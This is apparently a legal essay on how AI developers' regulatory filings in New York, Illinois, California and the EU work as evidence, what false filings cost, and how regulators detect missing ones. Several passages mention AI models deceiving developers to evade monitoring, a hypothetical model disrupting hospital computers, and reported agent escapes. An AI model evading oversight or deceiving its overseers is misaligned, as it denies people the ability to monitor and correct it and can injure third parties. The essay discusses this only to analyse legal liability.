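Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of what they file off a public list. Article 52(6) of the AI Act protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and Article 78 imposes a general duty of confidentiality on the Commission and national authorities. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is in fact secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. The name of a model on sale to the public can't meet that definition. Its exact training compute might, since many developers don't publish the figure and rivals could use it to estimate costs. A model's systemic-risk classification is somewhere in between. It suggests that the provider probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, but for a well-known model this reveals little new.

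Timing makes a bigger difference. The developer in the earlier example had to notify the Commission before pre-training began. If the Commission published the name at once, competitors would learn of the project months before its release. Article 52(6) doesn't require that, because a planned model is not yet a model with systemic risk. Once the total passes 10^25 FLOP during the run, however, the model arguably belongs on the list, even though the developer hasn't announced it publicly. The Commission could reasonably wait until release to publish the entry, but if the developer never releases the model, the entry might never be published.

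Some information is kept from the public for security reasons. New York leaves the contact persons off its list, presumably because a criminal could impersonate DIGIT to them, or them to DIGIT. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

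Anyone in the EU can also ask the Commission for a notification under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on access to its documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. A journalist might therefore get the name of a released model and the date of its notification, with the compute figure blacked out. However, the Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents in merger and cartel files are confidential, and the Commission might ask for the same presumption for AI notifications. No court has decided whether it applies to them.

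In a 2022 case about Luxembourg's register of beneficial owners, the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened such registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. The judgment doesn't bind New York, but it shows that a legislature can have good reason to collect owners' names without publishing them.

Publishing the status of a developer or model while keeping the technical details confidential seems a sensible compromise, and resembles the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023. A customer mostly needs to know whether a model is registered, under which names and as of what date, and none of this would help anyone copy or steal a released model. The compromise works less well for unreleased models, where even the name may be sensitive. Outsiders would also have to trust the regulator to do its job, and California's annual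 report, which anonymises incidents, would only partly let them check.

A legislature that wanted the list to count against customers would have to write that rule itself. The EU's company directive is probably the best model, because notice begins with publication and people who could not have known are protected for the first fifteen days. The rule would also need to cover product names as well as company names, and specify which facts a customer is treated as knowing. Without that limit, a developer might argue that its customers had accepted every risk described in its filing, including risks described in parts they were not allowed to read.

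## What a filing proves and what it does not excuse

A developer can't easily disown a document it filed itself. If it reported in a summary to California that one of its models sometimes evades monitoring, a person whom the model later injures can use the summary to show that the developer knew of the danger. Filing helps the developer much less, because in New York, Illinois, California and the EU it brings neither official approval nor immunity from claims for damages.

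### The developer's own words in an American court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, however, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent offers it. A company's own statements include those made by people it has authorised to speak on the subject. State rules vary, mostly on statements by ordinary employees, but a company has plainly authorised whoever files with a regulator on its behalf.

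The rule applies only when a developer's statement is offered against the developer. A plaintiff can offer a developer's risk summary to prove that a model evaded monitoring. If the developer offers the same summary to prove that its safeguards worked, the summary is hearsay, and the developer needs a hearsay exception or a witness who can testify about the safeguards.

A filed statement isn't conclusive, because the developer may show that it was mistaken or measured something else. The developer in the earlier example reported 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to the European Commission. Suppose it never filed in New York because it believed it was below the threshold there. The attorney general could offer the European figure as the developer's own statement, and a court would probably admit it. The developer could then argue that New York's definition leaves out the computing that produced answers during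 reinforcement learning, which would put the total below the threshold. The figure can't settle that question of law, but it would be good evidence of how much computing took place and that the developer knew it was close to the threshold.

Many of these documents are secret, but that doesn't keep them out of court. The New York State Legislature exempted incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar exemption. These exemptions limit what the public can get from the state, but they don't create a privilege that would let a developer withhold its own copy from an opponent in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could ask for that copy in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and the judge could order the plaintiff to keep it confidential.

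### Evidence before the European Commission

The AI Act has no detailed rules of evidence for fining proceedings, so the closest guide is EU competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies. In cartel cases, the EU courts mainly ask whether evidence is reliable. They treat a company's statement against its own interest as particularly reliable, but the Commission still has to prove the breach.

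A notification may prove more than the provider intended. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 23 November and claims that it learned on 9 November that its model would pass 10^25 FLOP. If the notification bases its compute estimate on a training plan from September, that suggests the provider already knew in September and filed about two months late.

A provider probably can't refuse to give its compute figure on the ground that the figure would incriminate it. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and documents but may not force it to admit an infringement. The compute figure is a fact, but a provider that confirmed it had notified late on purpose would be admitting an infringement. No court has yet applied *Orkem* to the AI Act.

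### False and misleading filings

A developer that expects its filing to be used in court may want to keep it vague, but the false-statement rules limit how vague it can be because they also cover misleading statements.

In New York, Section 1421, as worded in Assembly bill A. 9449, forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. The rule isn't limited to filings, so it would cover a chief executive's interview as well as a risk summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites the amended Act as S.8828, so a lawyer pleading a case should check the wording there.

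A developer can violate Section 1421 without intending to deceive. The section exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is a violation. This makes the standard close to negligence. The section doesn't specify who must prove good faith, but a court might well require the developer to, since the developer is relying on the exception. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the same rule and exception.

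The rule for New York's disclosure statement is stricter. Under Section 1428, DIGIT may penalise a developer that "submits false information in its disclosure", and the section does not mention materiality or good faith. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct the information. If a developer omitted an owner on 1 January 2027 and added the name on 1 May, the penalty could reach $120,000. An innocent mistake may cost less in practice, because the developer could argue that it "fails to correct" an error only after discovering it, and DIGIT must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty.

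A false statement still seems to count as a filing, because section 1428 lists operating without a current statement and submitting false information as separate violations. The developer may have a bigger problem with the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a "compliant document". A disclosure statement with a false list of owners is arguably not compliant.

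Illinois adopted both New York rules in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Act requires incident reports and a disclosure statement much like New York's. From 1 January 2027, it also bans developers from operating without a statement, as New York does. Developers must renew the statement every year, instead of every two years as in New York.

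Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The article expressly covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, but a notification isn't such an answer, so the Commission would have to treat a false notification as a breach of Article 52. An estimate that is 25% too low would rarely be negligent if the provider followed the guidelines, which accept a 30% margin. A provider that calculated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and reported 8 × 10^24 by another would find it harder to argue that it wasn't negligent, because the guidelines rely on the provider's own best judgement.

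| Rule | What it covers | State of mind | Who can impose or seek a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1421; California, SB 53; Illinois, Section 10 | Statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and large developers' statements about following their frameworks | No intent needed; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | State attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| New York, Section 1428; Illinois, Section 18 | Anything in the disclosure statement | None stated | DIGIT, or the Illinois emergency management agency, after a hearing |
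| EU, AI Act, Article 101 | Misleading answers to formal requests, and breaches of the Act | Intention or negligence | European Commission |

The ban on false risk statements applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois cover only large ones. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue could lie about its model's risks and face no civil penalty under either clause.

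The American rules may also not cover a false compute figure, because the amount of computing isn't in itself a statement about catastrophic risk. If DIGIT added a compute question to its form, a wrong answer would fall under the stricter rule for disclosure statements, even if the developer made an honest arithmetic mistake. DIGIT would therefore need to explain how to count compute and how much error it accepts.

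Ordinary criminal law also applies. Section 175.30 of New York's Penal Law makes it an offence to offer a public office a written instrument for filing while knowing that it contains false information. Prosecutors would have to prove that the filer knew the information was false, which the civil rules don't require.

### Registration compared with approval

American medical device law distinguishes registration from approval. Under 21 CFR 807.39, registering a device establishment "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". A company that creates an impression of official approval by mentioning its registration misbrands the device, which is itself a violation. A similar distinction would matter if a company accused of selling a dangerous AI model argued that it had complied by registering.

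The New York and Illinois acts have no such rule for AI developers, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to them. A disclosure statement need not contain any safety information, so an official who reads it may not learn whether the developer's models are safe. A developer that files and pays satisfies the ban on operating without a statement, but its other duties don't change. Both acts also provide that their duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing rights or remedies.

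A developer could still truthfully advertise that it is "registered with New York State". If the advertisement suggested that the state had checked its models, it might be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk and might also breach general consumer law. A rule like 807.39 would settle whether such an advertisement is lawful.

In the EU, notifying is separate from signing the code of practice, though the two are easily confused. The European Commission describes the code as measures that providers may use to comply with Articles 53(1) and 55(1), which cover documentation, copyright and systemic risk. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. A provider that signs the code but ignores its measures can still fail to demonstrate compliance.

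A notification has no comparable effect. It shows that the provider told the Commission about a model, and perhaps that it did so on time, but it isn't evidence that the provider evaluated the model or secured its weights. Signing the code doesn't replace notification either, because the code doesn't cover Article 52.

### The search for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. The enacted laws contain a few narrow safe harbours, but none protects a developer from a damages claim for having filed.

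Section 17 of the Illinois Act is the widest provision that treats following a federal rule as complying with state law. It works like California's provision for designated federal rules, but the federal rule must also require independent audits. A developer that follows such a rule counts, to that extent, as complying with the whole Act. The New York and California provisions cover only incident reporting. Even the Illinois provision settles only whether the developer complied with that Act, and a person injured by the model would be suing under other law.

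The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, and the injured person could cite a warning in it that the developer ignored.

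Medical device law suggests how thorough an official review must be before it protects a company from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared as substantially equivalent to older devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval, a detailed review of safety and effectiveness, blocks many claims under state law. Both decisions depended on a clause in the federal device statute that overrides certain state requirements. A company that files a disclosure statement in New York gets neither that detailed review nor the protection of such a clause.

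The European Commission limits its guidelines to the AI Act and says that they don't apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". A provider that correctly concludes from the guidelines that its model is outside the systemic-risk class can rely on that conclusion with the Commission, but not against a patient who claims that the model was defective. The new Product Liability Directive does excuse a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but that defence wouldn't help a provider that had only notified the Commission, because a duty to notify doesn't require any particular design.

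### Whether a missing filing shows negligence

Failing to file may count against a developer in a negligence claim. The injured person normally has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Breaking a safety statute can make carelessness easier to prove. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. Illinois courts usually treat such a violation as evidence of negligence, which a jury may weigh against other facts.

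The case for liability starts from the purpose of these laws. New York's legislature found that developers need to take due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, and that officials need timely information about incidents. On this argument, a developer that hid from officials was avoiding a safety rule.

A claimant would struggle to show that a developer's failure to file caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose to a patient in New York, and its developer never filed a disclosure statement. Telling DIGIT the names of the company's shareholders wouldn't have changed the model's answer. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't itself prove negligence, because she still had to show that he had treated her without proper skill.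 A missing disclosure statement is weaker evidence of negligence, since a licence at least relates to skill. The legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice, but it wrote nothing similar for AI developers.

An injured person has a better argument if the developer failed to report an incident. Suppose a developer discovers in March that its model deceived it to evade monitoring, doesn't report this to California, and in June the same fault disrupts a hospital's computers and injures a patient. The patient could argue that a report would have led officials to warn hospitals in time, but a court might find that too speculative because SB 53 doesn't require the state to warn anyone. The patient would have a stronger claim, with or without a report, that the developer knew of the fault and kept running the model.

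The New York and Illinois acts both provide that they create no private right of action for violations, which leaves room for dispute over whether an injured person can base a negligence claim on a missing filing. A developer would argue that such a claim is the kind of lawsuit the acts forbid. The injured person could reply that negligence law existed before the statute, that the statute preserves existing remedies, and that the violation is only evidence of negligence. American courts have not treated such clauses uniformly. The injured person's argument seems stronger when there is other proof of carelessness, and the developer's seems stronger when the claim rests entirely on the missing filing.

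Wilson Sonsini points out that California's SB 53 has no comparable express disclaimer, although only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The act does let employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, so a developer could argue that the legislature knew how to create a private claim and chose not to create one for missing reports.

European claimants who rely on a breached duty must also show that it was meant to protect people. The Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. Under German law, a person who breaches a statute meant to protect others is liable for the resulting damage. The duty to reduce systemic risks might meet one of these tests. The duty to notify is less likely to, because it mainly gives the Commission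 information. No court has decided either point.

### Who checks that a filing is true

Regulators mostly see what developers choose to write, so a filing's value depends on whether someone independent checks it. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois's Act the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The Act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

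Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and other material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and how good its internal controls are, and the lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions.

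The required audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading risk statements. The disclosure statement is in Section 18 and incident reporting is in Section 15, so the audit covers neither. A company also hires an auditor only after accepting that it is a large frontier developer. If it wrongly calculates its training compute as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it will not hire an auditor, and nobody will check the calculation.

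An audit report can also become evidence, but it is the auditor's statement, not the developer's. If a plaintiff offers it to prove that the developer broke its framework, the developer could object that it is hearsay. The plaintiff might answer that the developer adopted the report by publishing it, but that argument is weak when the law required publication. The developer's own summary isn't open to that objection.

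California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The act requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one.

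The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own work, and their staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The agency can remove an auditor for a violation, but must first give it notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation. California's register of auditors is therefore more like a licence than New York's register of developers, since DIGIT has no express power to remove anyone.

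The California agency must also publish a statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. This requirement is similar to the medical-device rule, but it applies to auditors.

The Illinois and California systems are not yet coordinated. Illinois audits begin a year before California's register of auditors opens. AB 1405 requires auditors to list the California laws under which they work, so "state law" there probably means California law. A San Francisco firm that audits only for Illinois may therefore not need to register. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would license verification organisations and require large developers to use them, and that Virginia is studying a similar system.

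## What happens when a developer does not file

If a developer never files its disclosure statement, New York can charge it $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company large enough to have to file. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if the provider never notifies it. But both regulators first have to discover that a filing is missing, and experience with older reporting duties suggests that many companies don't comply if nobody checks.

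### Fines compared with revenue

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day adds up to $365,000 over a full year. A large frontier developer has annual group revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a year without filing is less than 0.1% of its revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $365,000 in about ten minutes. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, allows DIGIT to impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing.

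DIGIT may also charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed", meaning the developer's unpaid share of administrative costs. It is unclear whether this charge replaces the debt or is added to it, so a developer that owed $2 million could end up paying $2 million or $4 million. A developer that never filed has probably never received a bill, in which case its competitors have been covering its share. If one of the five developers sharing the cost equally in the earlier example did not file, the other four would each pay $2.5 million instead of $2 million, which gives them a reason to report it.

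These penalties come "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act. The attorney general can sue a large developer for violations, including failure to transmit a required document, and seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. The words "in addition to" make it difficult for a developer to argue that a missing disclosure statement falls only under Section 1428, which has its own penalty. If both penalties apply, not filing costs up to $1.365 million plus assessments in the first year, or about 0.27% of revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million.

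California does not require a disclosure statement, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document. A large developer that ignored SB 53 for a year and released two models in that time would have failed to produce one framework, two transparency reports and four quarterly summaries, so it could owe up to $7 million. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might well treat some of these failures as one violation.

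The EU's maximum fine is much higher. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, gives it as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a startup with €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the fine for notifying two days late should be far below the maximum.

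| Penalty for a missing filing | Maximum | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, daily penalty | $365,000 for a year | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| New York, attorney general | $1 million for a first violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| California, attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | 3% |

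The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. A provider that should have notified in October 2025 but did so in June 2026 could argue that the Commission can't fine it for the delay. The argument would not protect a provider that still hadn't notified in August.

Fines in Asia are smaller. South Korea's AI Basic Act caps them at 30 million won, or about $20,000. China's algorithm rules allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, if a provider fails to file and then refuses to correct this, or if the case is serious. Chinese authorities can also order the provider to suspend updates to its service, which would worry most companies more than the fine.

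### Stopping the model

Section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate a frontier model without a statement, but it doesn't expressly let DIGIT shut the model down. New York's attorney general has a broader power. Under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, she can ask a court to order a business to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct. Running a model for months without a statement might qualify. The developer could normally end the case by filing the same day, so the power would mainly be useful for pressuring developers to file.

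The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, take risk-mitigation measures, or give access to the model for evaluation, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Recalling a safe model over a missing notification would be hard to justify as proportionate. The Commission would have a better case if the provider had also failed to meet its safety duties. A recall would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because the provider can't retrieve the copies.

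Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. He thinks having to stop using a system until someone proves it compliant could hurt a business more than a one-time penalty. This seems right for companies that have built a product on a single model.

### The developer's contracts

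Section 1428 doesn't void a developer's contracts if it fails to file, and no court has considered whether a customer could use that failure to escape a contract. The closest New York precedent is probably *Benjamin v. Koeppel* (1995). New York requires lawyers to register and pay a fee every two years, and the state's highest court held that a lawyer who hadn't done so could still sue for his share of a legal fee. The disclosure statement must also be filed every two years with a payment, so a developer could reasonably expect the same result.

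Section 1312 of New York's Business Corporation Law bars out-of-state corporations that do business in the state without registering from suing in its courts until they register and pay what they owe the state, but it leaves their contracts valid. The legislature could have applied the same rule to AI developers. It would probably encourage filing better than a penalty of $1,000 a day, because a company will quickly file a form if it has to sue a customer for $50 million.

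Other contracts may carry a more immediate risk. Loan agreements often require the borrower to comply with the law, so a developer that misses its filing could breach the agreement even if DIGIT never notices.

### How a regulator finds a missing filing

When a developer does not file, a regulator can start with outside estimates of training compute. These are fairly reliable if the developer has published the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, but much rougher for closed models. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and even those with the best grade can be off by a factor of about three in either direction. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. Such an estimate would justify questioning the developer but would rarely prove a breach.

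The AI Office can also rely on its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground covers a model that its developer should have notified to the Commission but didn't. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. No alert about such a model appears to have become public.

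A formal request for information may be the most direct way to obtain the training compute figure. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which must include the computing power used for training under Annex XI to the AI Act. The AI Office can therefore ask for the figure even if the provider believes its model is below the threshold. Providers of open-source models outside the systemic-risk class are exempt, so a provider that wrongly places its model outside that class may have no documentation ready to send, but the Commission can still ask it for the information.

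Insiders are probably the best source on secret training runs. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security. The general complaints tool is neither anonymous nor meant for breaches by model providers. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel. Help Net Security says it covers Articles 53 to 55, which would exclude notification under Article 52. Mondaq says the right to complain covers infringements of the AI Act generally, which is closer to the wording of Article 89(2).

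The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up on all this. It had 140 staff when Virkkunen answered a question from the European Parliament, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Even if a test shows that a model is highly capable, it can't show how much compute was used to train it.

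In New York, DIGIT will easily recognise the biggest developers, since newspapers report on their models and revenue. It would have more trouble identifying a large retailer that quietly trains a foundation model for its own use. The retailer's revenue is public, but perhaps only its engineers and its cloud supplier know how much compute it used. New York's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. In California, SB 53's own whistleblower protections are narrower and mainly cover staff responsible for handling critical safety risks.

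### The first EU requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He concludes from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

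According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring or misleadingly answering a request titled "Simple request for information", whereas replies to simple requests about certain AI systems are optional.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, asking specifically how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). ECO published her remarks on 9 November, which puts the questions on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached the companies in October. Both dates could be right, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests. It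 also says their replies arrived on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been fined over the incidents.

These cases concern risk assessment and incidents, and nobody has suggested that either company failed to notify a model. But they show a weakness in supervision that relies on companies' filings. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If the Commission misses incidents at two of the most closely watched developers in the world, it could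 easily miss a training run at a company it has never dealt with.

### A check of training-data summaries

The best evidence so far on compliance with the AI Act concerns a different duty, publishing summaries of training data under Article 53(1)(d). In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 summaries, evaluated 38, and thought 20 models lacked one. The lab left out models whose providers have until 2027 to publish.

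The researchers graded the summaries against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note, using a method from their peer-reviewed paper. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. None listed the websites they crawled themselves, though the Commission asks for them in its template.

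By these figures, about a third of the expected summaries were missing, but that is a rough estimate. The researchers often could not find a summary with simple searches and came across some by accident, so a few of the missing 20 may exist. They also had to decide what counts as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers accepted that OpenAI might not need a second one if Sol was built on Luna.

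The study can't show how many providers have failed to notify the Commission, because notifications are sent privately, whereas anyone can look for a summary on a website. Compliance could be better with notification than with summaries, because notification affects fewer and larger companies, or worse, because outsiders can't see who has not notified. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's view that larger companies had been more hesitant than some smaller ones to share information, including the summaries.

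### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when companies decide whether a duty applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement.

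In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each could have decided that its tool left enough to human judgement to be exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

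The city hadn't done much better, according to a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, which job applicants are unlikely to file about a tool they don't know exists, and it had received only two in about two years.

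Low fines alone can't explain the low number of filings. The city may fine a violator $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for a year could bring fines of up to $546,500, more than a frontier developer would owe over the same period under New York State's daily penalty.

A frontier developer also decides for itself whether it has passed the threshold. But there are far fewer frontier developers than employers in New York City, and 10^26 operations is a more precise test than the city's "substantial assistance". I expect DIGIT to find the well-known developers easily and to have the city's problem mostly with companies near the threshold.

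### Clinical trials in the United States

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post the results within a year of the main data collection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor that doesn't comply up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of a notice (both amounts are before adjustment for inflation).

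Early compliance was poor. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,327 trials that probably had to report results. Of these, 13% had reported within a year, and 38% had reported by the study's cut-off in September 2013.

A more detailed rule took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under it and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Industry sponsors and sponsors that ran many trials did better. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where most of the duties fall on large companies.

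Sponsors had little reason to fear a fine. The FDA had fined no one by April 2021, when it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance, more than four years after the new rule took effect. The notice went to Acceleron Pharma, which then submitted its results. A 2022 review by a federal inspector general found that about half of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health had not met the reporting requirements.

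Missing trial results were fairly easy to find, because the register showed which trials had started and when they ended, but the FDA didn't act on them. An equivalent for frontier models would be a public entry at the start of training and a second document due by a fixed date afterwards. The EU requires the first filing but doesn't yet have a public list, and New York's list won't name any models. AI regulators will therefore have trouble detecting developers who don't file, as happened with the hiring law, and they could also become as reluctant as the FDA to impose fines.

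### Developers with no local office

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Open-source models are exempt unless they are classified as posing systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaching its duties, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A provider that hides a large model therefore also has to hide it from its representative or find one willing to break the law.

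Chinese developers will test how well this works. Some of them also received the August requests, according to Arab48. AIAL found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei.

A Commission fine is enforceable through the national courts of EU countries, so a company with offices, bank accounts or paying customers there risks losing money or property. Collecting from a company with no assets in the EU is harder, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's penalties and the Commission probably couldn't count on Chinese courts either. For such a company, losing access to the EU market is the more serious threat, though it has little effect on a developer that gives its weights away.

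New York doesn't require an AI developer to have a local representative. The contact persons named in a disclosure statement can be anywhere, and a developer that doesn't file won't have named any. A court would need to find enough connection between the developer and the state to impose an enforceable judgment. Selling subscriptions to thousands of New Yorkers should be enough, but posting a free model that New Yorkers happen to download is a much weaker connection. If the developer is based in Beijing or Hangzhou, New York would also have to collect the penalty of $1,000 a day there.

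### Challenges based on freedom of speech

American developers can challenge the filing requirement itself under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have used it against other laws that force them to disclose information. The outcome depends mostly on which test the court applies, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three.

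Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what a speaker must say, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient with laws on commercial speech. Under the *Central Hudson* test, such a law must directly advance a substantial government interest without demanding more than necessary. Under the still more lenient *Zauderer* test, the government may require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

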